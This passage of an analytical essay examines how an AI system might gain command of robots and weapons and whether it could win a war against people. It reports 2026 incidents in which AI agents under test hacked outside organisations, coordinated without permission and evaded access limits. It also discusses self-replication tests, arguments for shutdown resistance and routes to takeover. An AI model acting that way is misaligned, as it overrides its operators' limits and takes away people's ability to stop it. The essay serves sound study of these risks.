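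Newer models do better on some simulated tests. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, averaged 57.4 per cent on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. That beat the previous best by 10.8 percentage points, with the biggest gain on combinations of tasks not in its training data. These scores are not comparable with the 12.4 per cent because the tasks are different.

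### Robots in paid work

A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, usually with two arms and two legs. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, according to RUSI, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Chinese companies had close to 90 per cent of the world market. Total humanoid sales were still far below the hundreds of thousands of industrial robots that factories installed that year.

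Humanoids also do less work than their sales suggest, because many buyers are universities, software developers and companies that put on shows. The paid jobs are mostly simple and repetitive. Agility Robotics's Digit has moved plastic bins in an American warehouse, and robots from the company Figure have loaded metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Both jobs need some mobility and a secure grip but are much easier than finding and repairing a fault.

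Rivière and Denain, who assessed robots task by task for the research group Epoch AI, found that companies already use autonomous navigation commercially, for example in robots that deliver food in several cities, but do not yet use robots for most industrial and household tasks. Brooks notes that people remotely monitor even driverless taxis and occasionally send them instructions.

People also stand by to help robots that handle objects. Physical Intelligence quotes a business partner whose robots pack customers' orders and have become faster and more successful with each new model, which the partner says means "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". People therefore still step in, but the quotation does not show how often. That frequency would matter a great deal to the machine side. If a robot packs 150 items an hour and needs help with 1 per cent of them, somebody has to intervene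 every 40 minutes. One person could look after a large group of such robots, but without that person each might soon stop.

In Ukraine, soldiers use small wheeled and tracked vehicles to take ammunition, food and water to the front and to bring back the wounded. Aerial drones have made the last few kilometres so dangerous that a slow machine can be a better choice than a crewed lorry. An operator usually still steers the vehicle by video from a safer place. Other soldiers load it, charge its batteries, repair it, and lift casualties on board if they can't climb. If it tips over in a crater or loses its radio link, soldiers may have to abandon it or go out to recover it.

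An AI system could take over driving before it could take over the other physical work. Off-road driving is harder than following a mapped city street, but it mostly requires mobility, the more mature of the two physical abilities. RUSI commentator Andreas Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies rather than fight. A machine side could therefore inherit many transport vehicles but have too few machines to load or repair them.

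### The case for rapid progress

Optimists expect robots to become cheap first. Urbanski writes that the parts of a Western humanoid cost nearly three times as much as those of a Chinese one, so Western makers could cut their costs a lot. Civilian and military robots may also share motors, batteries and sensors, so growing sales of one can lower the price of the other. A cheap robot can be worth using even if it is slow, as Binder's calculation for factory workers showed.

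Shared learning is a stronger reason for optimism. Each human mechanic has to learn how to replace a pump, but once one robot has learned, a company can copy the skill to every compatible robot it owns. The shirt-folding test suggests that some skills can even transfer between robots with very different bodies. In about six weeks of continuous operation, 10,000 robots could each record 1,000 hours of useful work. That would produce 10 million hours of data, 100 times as much as Xiaomi's model used, but the robots would first have to be good enough for someone to give them the work.

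AI might also design better robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with the biggest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing robot hands involves both kinds of work. An AI system could simulate thousands of finger designs in a day, but checking that a finger survives 5,000 hours of use takes about seven months of continuous running, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear it out faster.

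The lack of durable fingers is an obstacle to general-purpose robots. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, which still relies mainly on suction cups and on grippers with two parallel jaws, much like those of the 1960s.

### Brooks's argument and the replies

Brooks thinks today's humanoids will not learn dexterity, however much money investors spend on training them. Their makers promise a robot that can do any manual job without changes to the workplace. That would require human-level dexterity, which depends on touch. But Tesla and Figure have said they are training their humanoids largely on videos of people at work, which do not record touch.

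Brooks rejects enthusiasts' argument that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images from raw data and so could learn to control hands the same way. Engineers first divided the sound into frequency bands that preserve what human listeners need, and they modelled the structure of image networks on part of an animal's visual system. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for touch. He considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades, and he thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but he discloses this and his argument does not depend on it.

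Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long. The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she did eventually light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice, which a robot lacks. Even so, a robot that slow might be acceptable in a factory that never closes. When one of his readers made a similar point, Brooks replied that current methods would not learn the tasks at all, so speed was not his objection.

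Three months later, a result from Physical Intelligence weakened that claim. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed 15 household challenges for humanoids, many of them chosen because he thought they would need better hands or a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* (2026), Holson says the robots had no force sensors. Their wrist cameras showed how far the rubber on their grippers bent, or how much a knife crushed the bread, and the robots estimated the force from that. The company had completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months, and Holson cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

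The robots were not dependable, however. They succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average and got 72 per cent of the way through the tasks. Partial progress may be of little use in a repair, since a pump with one missing seal still leaks. The company had also trained the model specifically for these tasks, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. Holson warns that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards handling more variety seems to need about ten times as much data.

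The result shows that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than even a sceptical roboticist expected. It does not refute everything Brooks wrote, because Physical Intelligence used robot arms with simple grippers instead of human-like hands, and people trained them by remote control rather than with videos of human workers. Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and picking out an object by feel is still a good one. A mechanic also works by feel when tightening a hidden bolt behind an engine, where a camera on the wrist may show nothing useful. Brooks is arguing against the belief that ordinary video will be enough. A robot could also carry touch sensors, and he does not object to that.

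### Work redesigned for robots

The machine side would not need robots that can work in unmodified human workplaces, which is the promise Brooks attacks. It could build vehicles with batteries that slide out on rails, and servers that a simple gripper can replace. Brooks describes a small commercial example, in which shipping companies' soft packaging and robots' suction cups developed together so that robots could pick up parcels more easily. He expects the "humanoids" of 15 years from now to have wheels, specialised sensors and one to three arms.

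Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, because its legs can strike hard when it falls. This danger keeps humanoids out of many shared workplaces. A hostile force could also ignore the risk to people, although a heavy robot that falls in a data centre may break something the force needs.

Redesign would take time and a lot of construction, much of which would need hands. Existing power stations, mines and chip factories were built for human workers, and have cramped spaces, old valves and improvised repairs. A machine side that captured these sites would have to maintain them as they are until it could replace them. As with factories, it would be in a much better position if people had already rebuilt the sites to save money by using robots.

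### How close robots are to replacing human hands

Robots have demonstrated part of the remaining physical work. They already navigate well enough for some deliveries and warehouse work, and they can do a widening range of short manual tasks, including some they have not practised. But people still load, coach, supervise and rescue them. Physical Intelligence's robots can often do a single new task, but a robot with a 70 per cent chance of success at each of five new tasks would complete all five only about 17 per cent of the time.

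A fair test of the whole requirement would be whether robots could run an ordinary power station or data centre for a year, including unexpected repairs, with no people on site or helping remotely. The robots would also have to repair one another, whereas human technicians maintained and repaired the robots used by Ai and colleagues.

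## How armed machines could come under the command of an AI system

An AI system that could do all the technical jobs of a war would still need to gain control of the weapons, factories and robots, and to keep control when their owners tried to take them back. Armed forces might hand over authority gradually. The system might instead take over machines that people had already built and connected, or have new ones built for it. In each case, it would also need a reason to fight people.

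### Handing over authority step by step

A gradual handover would put an AI system in command only if militaries let software decide where to attack, when to launch and how to supply the force, as well as which targets to strike. People would also have to lose the ability to overrule it. No government has announced a plan to do this, but the worry is that many small steps, each sensible on its own, could lead to it anyway.

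Armed forces gain reaction time by taking the first steps towards machine control of weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship 20 seconds after the ship's radar detects it at 6 kilometres. If an officer needs 15 seconds to read the display and approve a shot, only 5 seconds remain for the guns to stop the missile. POST, the British Parliament's science office, notes that automatic air defences react faster than a human operator, and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them.

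Attacking forces are now under similar pressure. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, from Queen Mary University of London, cites an American think tank's estimate that an AI system could let small army teams make as many as 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, one person approving every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Jamming also gives militaries a reason to let drones choose their own targets. Suppose 100 drones reach the target area and jamming cuts off 70 of them. Only 30 can attack if they need approval, but all 100 can if they choose for themselves. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone to a target already selected, makes up only part of the difference. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

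Both pressures come from competition. An army that requires human approval is slower and easier to jam than one that doesn't, so each government may drop the requirement even if it would prefer that both sides keep it. Warwick made this arms-race argument in 1997, and officials began making a version of it in public in 2026.

### The debates of 2026

Since 2022, British policy has required a suitable degree of human involvement whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to remove the person when necessary, because its adversaries would not observe the same limits. According to a summary by the Greek news site in.gr, he added that this was consistent with existing policy, and that some British missile systems could already find and strike targets with limited human intervention.

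Carns had support within the military, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. In February the government had also begun reviewing its regulations on uncrewed and autonomous systems. Legal experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions.

Britain's ambitions have since grown, but its official position on human involvement has hardly changed. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a new government that has "doubled down" on military AI. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the defence readiness and industry minister, promised Parliament "context-appropriate human involvement" and said that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force. Context-appropriate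 involvement could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that an officer chose an area and a type of target an hour earlier.

Other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar limits, according to Semafor. The United States has gone further in writing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how its forces choose targets, but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The chapter also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

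The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future, but the difference between them shows how far the Pentagon thinks it may have to move from that practice.

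AI companies can resist the use of their models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with it by insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for this. But any one company's refusal will matter less if the Pentagon can switch to another supplier. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on June's presidential memorandum calls for rapid adoption of the most advanced models from multiple vendors and requires AI systems in the field to be steerable and controllable. The memorandum itself, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), keeps commanders accountable for protecting Americans' rights and orders a yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons.

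The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September, but the Pentagon is still working out its powers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

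The US Army's plans for autonomous systems extend beyond weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and other "fires", and resupply boats among the systems the Army wants to field faster, by the 2028 fiscal year. Resupply is one of the jobs that machines fighting a war against people would otherwise need human help to do. However, these plans are targets, and the Pentagon has missed many earlier ones.

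Oversight of military AI is weak in places. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October audit in which GAO surveyed 10 officials from different military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although a doctrine in which AI acts "with human monitoring" depends on people doing so. The division that helps to teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

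### Why looser approval is not yet command

An army can stop approving individual strikes and still be firmly in command. It still decides which weapons to load, where to send them and when to stop, and its crews control the fuel and ammunition. Governments also have a much stronger reason to keep control of a whole force than of each shot, because they may accept a drone picking the wrong lorry, but a force that might disobey is a danger to the government that owns it.

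The risk grows if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven did targeting work that would otherwise take 2,000. If an army cut its targeting staff to that number, they could not do the work alone if the software failed or stopped following commands. For that reason alone, the army might hesitate to switch the software off during a war. An army that kept a larger trained staff and regularly practised without the software could take back command much more easily.

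A gradual handover is the most plausible way for AI to gain authority over large numbers of weapons, because militaries are already paying for the early steps. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker, and none of the 2026 documents gives software the power to start a campaign or refuse an order to end one.

### Taking over machines that are already connected

Vermeer and colleagues set out the second possibility in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, where they warn that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile user of AI. Many robots receive instructions or updates over a network. An attacker who found a weakness that many of them shared could send new instructions to all of them, and advanced AI on board would let them carry out those instructions intelligently. Smith and colleagues used this kind of attack for their exercise.

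A table in the paper sorts threats by attacker and severity. Individual criminals might use robots to stalk or extort people, and at worst cause a single mass-casualty event. Organised groups could progress from threats to a terror campaign and then to several mass-casualty events. Hostile states could begin by intimidating leaders and their families, and end with general warfare waged by people, AI and robots together.

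All the attackers in the table are human. Vermeer and colleagues mention a rogue or misaligned AI only in the text, as another possible leader of a large-scale attack. Since they also exclude machines that an enemy state builds for war, most of the paper is about people misusing civilian robots. The paper is therefore better evidence that a mass hijacking would be dangerous than that an AI system would carry one out by itself.

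The most detailed example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The attack would endanger about 1 million people and disrupt a third of US container-shipping capacity. Recovery might be slow, because robots could have replaced many of the trained people needed for repairs.

The paper's projection of millions of machines combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, most of which have no hands. A hijacked delivery van can block a road or hit someone, but it cannot rearm another vehicle or repair a power line. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that are mobile and dexterous and have enough onboard computing power to run AGI, but nobody makes such robots yet. Civilian robots are usually unarmed, and small military drones need soldiers to arm and launch them. A takeover might therefore cause terrible damage in its first hours without giving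 the attacker an army that could keep fighting.

### What stands in a hijacker's way

Robots vary a great deal, which limits how many a single flaw could expose. If 5 million robots were divided evenly among 50 incompatible designs, a flaw in one design would expose 100,000 of them, or 2 per cent. But if one design accounted for 40 per cent of the robots, a flaw in it would expose 2 million. Markets often become concentrated, although China's lead in humanoids is split among several firms. An AI system might also look for flaws in many designs at once, so variety would be more likely to delay a capable attacker than to stop it.

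Isolated networks are another obstacle, because an intruder on the internet cannot directly send orders to a weapon that has no connection to it. The separate, incompatible systems that GAO found in American operations centres are inefficient, but they would also hinder an intruder. Armies are now spending billions to connect such systems. Isolation can also fail, because people make mistakes when they set up networks, and even isolated equipment needs maintenance and new software, which could give an intruder a way in.

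People can also shut machines off physically. Most walking robots run for a few hours on a charge and small drones for much less, so cutting the electricity to charging stations would stop many within a day. Other machines, particularly vehicles with full fuel tanks, would keep running for longer. The people in charge would first have to realise what was happening and agree to black out a district that might include a hospital. They would also need people who could still reach the switch, as Dyer's example of the robot-run power station shows.

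The remedies in the RAND paper would strengthen these obstacles. Vermeer and colleagues propose designing robots for safety first, then adding security against tampering and hacking, and using the law for whatever risk remains. Their examples of possible rules include:

- barring AGI from the software that directly controls mobile robots, in favour of narrower AI trained for navigation and specific tasks
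- barring AGI from building or downloading such software without a person's authorisation
- allowing updates only when a robot is parked and wired to an approved charging station
- requiring a secure channel through which authorised people can steer or stop it
- giving each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power that its job needs

Updates by wire would weaken the "software update" scenario, because an attacker could no longer change a whole fleet by radio while it was working. The charging stations and the channel for human control would need strong protection, since whoever captured that channel could also steer the robots.

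Vermeer and colleagues find few if any broad restrictions on robots that would not hurt the economy, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. Inspectors would struggle to check so many machines, and a manufacturer could comply with the wording of a ban while evading its purpose. The researchers still recommend starting now, while designs are cheap to change. They would ban armed AGI robots in all civilian settings but accept that militaries might have them, so their rules would do little to stop militaries from gradually handing control to AI.

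### Having machines built for it

An AI system might have its own armed machines made instead of getting control of machines that others own. It would need either money or control of a factory, along with a supply of parts and a way to keep people from discovering what the machines were for.

Some of the steps by which an AI system could gain command of armed machines are fairly easy, since AI agents can already order components and small workshops can assemble drones. Suppliers rarely know what every customer intends, and a contractor who builds ordinary delivery robots would have no reason to be suspicious.

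An AI system's order for 4,000 drones might go unnoticed, since it would be only 0.1 per cent of what Ukraine built in 2025. But at the rate of Ukraine's drone strikes in June 2026, those drones would last less than 15 hours. A force large enough for a long war would need factories, electricity, explosives and rare-earth magnets in quantities that governments and suppliers would probably notice. It would also need human workers, because no factory comes close to producing everything it needs without them.

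A secret robot army is therefore much less likely than one that people build openly for their own purposes. If governments let AI design their weapons, manage the factories and write the control software, the machines could leave the factory with undetected flaws or loyalties. The AI system would then have gained its force through gradual delegation, as in the first case. One possible ban that Vermeer and colleagues discuss would apply here. It would prohibit completely autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits could justify the extreme risks.

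### The argument that many goals lead to power

The best-known explanation of why an AI system would use armed machines against people does not assume that it would hate them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a machine built only to play good chess. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't win games while off, and a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better. He argued that, without special precautions, the machine would pursue both aims with no regard for anyone's safety.

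The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished an AI system's final goals, which could be almost anything, from instrumental goals, which are useful steps towards them. Very different final goals can share the same instrumental ones, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. These shared goals include staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and gaining technology and resources.

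Shutdown is a special case because it leaves an AI system with only one outcome. Suppose a system can either be switched off or stay on and bring about any one of nine other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it will do better by staying on nine times in ten. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a more general result of this kind. The proof concerns ideal decision-makers that always choose the best action, and it considers the whole range of goals they might have. Developers don't pick goals at random but train AI systems to be helpful and to accept correction, so the proof cannot establish how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

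Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University, rejects the argument. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he writes that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal and does not imply a wish to dominate. He says people associate the two because both evolved in humans. He also finds the usual stories incoherent, because they assume that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would foolishly give it control of everything without testing it.

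Pinker's point about dominance is a good objection to the robots in films but doesn't answer Bostrom, who agrees that intelligence can serve almost any goal. The chess machine has no wish to dominate anyone. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because engineers do test their systems and can withhold control from one that behaves badly. This protection works only if the tests show how the system will behave later, when it has more power, and if competition leaves enough time to act on the results.

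Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and that machines will not have one unless people build it in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in an online debate that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. LeCun answered that designers would include safeguards in the robot's objectives and add more when they saw bad behaviour.

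By the end of this exchange, LeCun and Russell disagreed mostly about engineering. Both could accept that a badly specified goal might lead a machine to resist shutdown. LeCun expected designers to prevent or correct this without great difficulty, but Russell thought a sufficiently capable machine might leave them no chance to correct it.

Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that AI systems would tend to seek power, such systems would not necessarily go to war. An AI system that wanted more computers could earn money and rent them. Open fighting would put it at risk of being switched off, which Omohundro and Bostrom expect it to avoid.

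### What AI agents did in 2026

Until recently, this debate relied almost entirely on thought experiments and staged tests. In 2026, several AI systems did real damage that nobody had asked for.

In the largest incident, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

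METR's investigation suggested that the agents broke into another company mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. This fits a modest version of the instrumental argument, since the agents had a narrow goal and the break-in appeared to help them reach it. It also bears on Pinker's objection, because OpenAI was doing what he expects sensible engineers to do, and the harm came from the test itself.

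Other cases were similar. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as far back as April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. In September an agent that OpenAI was training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

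The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early version of the model GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. It attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model. The newer model may have done so more often because it was better able to complete such an attack, rather than because it was more inclined to try.

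These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can exceed their instructions, coordinate in large numbers without permission, and get past barriers that their developers trusted. They weaken the claim that isolation and testing will be enough. But they are poor evidence of a coming war. None involved weapons, and nothing published about them suggests that the agents wanted to fight or rule people. Many of the agents were assigned to attack computer systems and went beyond their targets, which is different from turning against their owners unprompted. About 500 of the agents in METR's count did not join the attack. OpenAI also still controlled the computers its agents ran on, and could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

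### Whether an AI system could copy itself

An AI system would be a much harder problem if its owners could no longer switch it off, which could happen if it ran copies of itself on computers they did not control. AISI tests for the ability to self-replicate. Its *RepliBench* (2025) divided this into obtaining computing power and money, getting the model's own files, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. The best model passed more than half of the 20 groups of tasks, but it had trouble with identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

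AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the caution may now be less reassuring.

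The score is also easy to misread. If self-replication took four stages and an AI system had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of completing all four. With 20 independent attempts, it would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts would not be independent, because a failure might alert defenders, or later attempts might meet the same obstacle. A successful copy would still be only software, so it would need a data centre with enough suitable chips and someone to pay for the electricity.

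AI agents have broken into computers, but no AI system has kept control of weapons, factories or robots despite their owners' efforts to recover them, so AI command of armed machines has not been demonstrated. The evidence on AI systems' goals is harder to classify because developers set up the tests in which most of the 2026 incidents began, but did not plan the intrusions, which affected real organisations.

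## Whether such a conflict would be a war, and who would win it

If an AI system gained command of an armed force and chose to fight, the result would depend partly on how many machines it had and how good each one was. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple way to weigh numbers against quality, and military analysts still use it as a starting point.

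### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester assumed that every fighter can always find an enemy to shoot at. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each of them is. Let M be the number of machines and D the number of human defenders, and let m and d be the rates at which one machine or one defender knocks out enemies:

rate of machine losses = d × D

rate of defender losses = m × M

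As the battle goes on, m × M² and d × D² shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays the same until one side has nothing left. Lanchester therefore measured a side's strength as the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of the number of fighters. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and can also absorb more.

Suppose 1,000 machines with an effectiveness of 1 meet 500 defenders with an effectiveness of 3. The machines' strength is 1 × 1,000², or 1,000,000, and the defenders' is 3 × 500², or 750,000. The machines win, and since the difference of 250,000 is the square of 500, they have 500 left. If 500 fresh defenders arrive before the machines replace their losses, the machines lose and about 408 defenders survive.

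| Battle | Machines' strength | Defenders' strength | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 machines against 500 defenders | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 500 machines |
| The 500 surviving machines against 500 fresh defenders | 250,000 | 750,000 | About 408 defenders |
| 1,000 machines, with losses replaced, against 500 fresh defenders | 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 500 machines |
| 1,000 machines against 1,000 defenders who arrive together | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 816 defenders |

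The machine side can win the first battle and still lose the war, because the defenders have reinforcements and it doesn't. It needs 866 machines to match the second group of defenders, so its factories would have to deliver at least 366 between the battles. If people could send 500 more defenders every month, the machine side would lose 500 machines in each victory, and the side that could keep replacing its losses for longer would win the war. A machine side with low production closure, meaning that it makes only a small share of its own inputs, could run out of machines even if it won every battle.

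The law leaves out terrain, ammunition, surprise, morale and retreat. It also assumes that fighters can see what they are shooting at. If both sides fire blindly into an area, a larger force offers more targets, and strength becomes effectiveness times number instead of effectiveness times number squared. The 1,000 machines would then have a strength of 1,000 and the 500 defenders a strength of 1,500. The defenders would win the first battle with about 167 left, so an outnumbered side has a strong reason to hide.

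Drones that explode on impact fit the law poorly too, because each attacks only once. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, also uses salvo equations, which the American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised for missile battles between ships. These equations assume that defences can stop only so many weapons at a time. If they can stop 80 drones, 20 get through when 100 arrive and 120 get through when 200 arrive, so doubling the attack makes it six times as damaging. Davis expects production of cheap, accurate weapons to accelerate, and sees a "Red Queen" effect in which each side has to keep adapting to avoid falling behind. That would be hard for a machine side whose factories could make only one design well.

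### What AI might change about fighting

In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six co-authors (2026) examine how AI might affect the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They advise the US military to use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

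ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* illustrates how numbers can outweigh quality by comparing 300 autonomous jets that can destroy nine enemies for every jet lost with 950 cheaper drones. The square law multiplies a force's quality by the square of its size. The jets therefore have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

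The 9-to-1 ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. RAND's analysts suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated enemy, and the square law implies that three times as many aircraft would cancel out that advantage. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20. In the past, a side that relied on numbers had to spend more in total, but with robots it might spend less. The Me 262 is only one example, though, and American pilots shot down many of those jets during take-off and landing, when they couldn't use their speed.

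Cheap drones would give the machine side an advantage only if it had more of them than people did, and at the start people would own nearly all of them. However, armies would have to be confident that the AI system could not take over their drones. An army that grounded its drones because it no longer trusted them would lose much of its strength.

AI can help to confuse an enemy as well as to find one. In 2019 the defence publication War on the Rocks carried an early version of this idea, describing "fog of war machines" that would plan deception automatically. Such software might send out decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. The side looking for those troops has to work out which reports from its many sensors refer to the same object. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast. If three sensors each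 report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match up their reports. Shortcuts often work well in practice, but an enemy that knows them can design decoys to defeat them.

Better ways to hide would help people defend themselves in cities, forests and mountains. They would also help a machine force conceal small drones and mobile computers, but its power stations would still be very hard to hide.

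RAND's analysts expect the basic structure of command to stay the same with AI. Senior commanders would still set objectives and local units would still decide how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. Greater intelligence can't replace information that hasn't arrived, which suggests that a brilliant AI commander would have less of an advantage over human generals than one might expect from its speed, at least wherever people could disrupt its communications.

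In cyber conflict, attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could help defenders by writing software with fewer flaws, but the AI tools would become targets too. An intruder who took over an AI security monitor would have access to the whole network it protected. People fighting AI systems would also have to ask whether they could trust their own defensive tools.

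The RAND researchers call their assessment preliminary, and they considered armies supplied by people. Their findings are therefore more useful for judging how a machine force would fight than how long it could last.

### Power, chips and data centres

The machine side would depend heavily on its data centres, which engineers can identify by their power use. If people cut the power to one, backup generators might run it for a few days, and then the AI system would need fuel deliveries or another site. It would also struggle to replace any advanced chips that people destroyed.

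People depend on many of the same networks as the AI system. Electricity runs the pumps that supply city water, and people use phones and computers to organise food deliveries, hospital care and payments. People lived without electricity for nearly all of history, but there were only about 1 billion of them in 1800, and there are more than 8 billion now. A permanent global blackout might stop the AI system and also starve a large part of humanity.

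If the grid failed, data centres would stop once their backup fuel ran out, but most people could survive for weeks on stored food if they had clean water. A short blackout would therefore favour people, provided they could restart the grid afterwards without restarting the AI system too. The AI system could improve its chances by spreading copies of itself over many smaller sites with their own solar panels and batteries, though these sites might not be able to run its best models.

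If people knew which computers the AI system was using, they could disconnect those and leave the rest of the network running. Otherwise, they would have to choose between shutting down computers they needed and leaving the AI system some to run on.

People would almost certainly win a war that began with today's technology, because human crews run the power stations, repair the data centres and load the weapons. That advantage would shrink as robots took over those jobs. If the machine side could one day meet all its own needs, it might outlast people, because each person killed would take about 18 years to replace.

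### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran exercises in 2025 to explore how a government might try to disconnect AI agents that had already spread. They held four two-hour sessions with 11 to 14 players in each, 50 in total. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players advised an imaginary president. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future so that players would have to work with roughly the technology and institutions that already existed.

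In the first turn, the players discussed the unexplained cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, a week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide, and some had taken over factories. They did not reply to anyone, and nobody knew what they wanted.

In every session the players wanted to shut down infected machines and protect vital services, but they thought the government was badly prepared to do either. They did not know which robots and control systems were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies owned most of the equipment, and many robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government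 would need.

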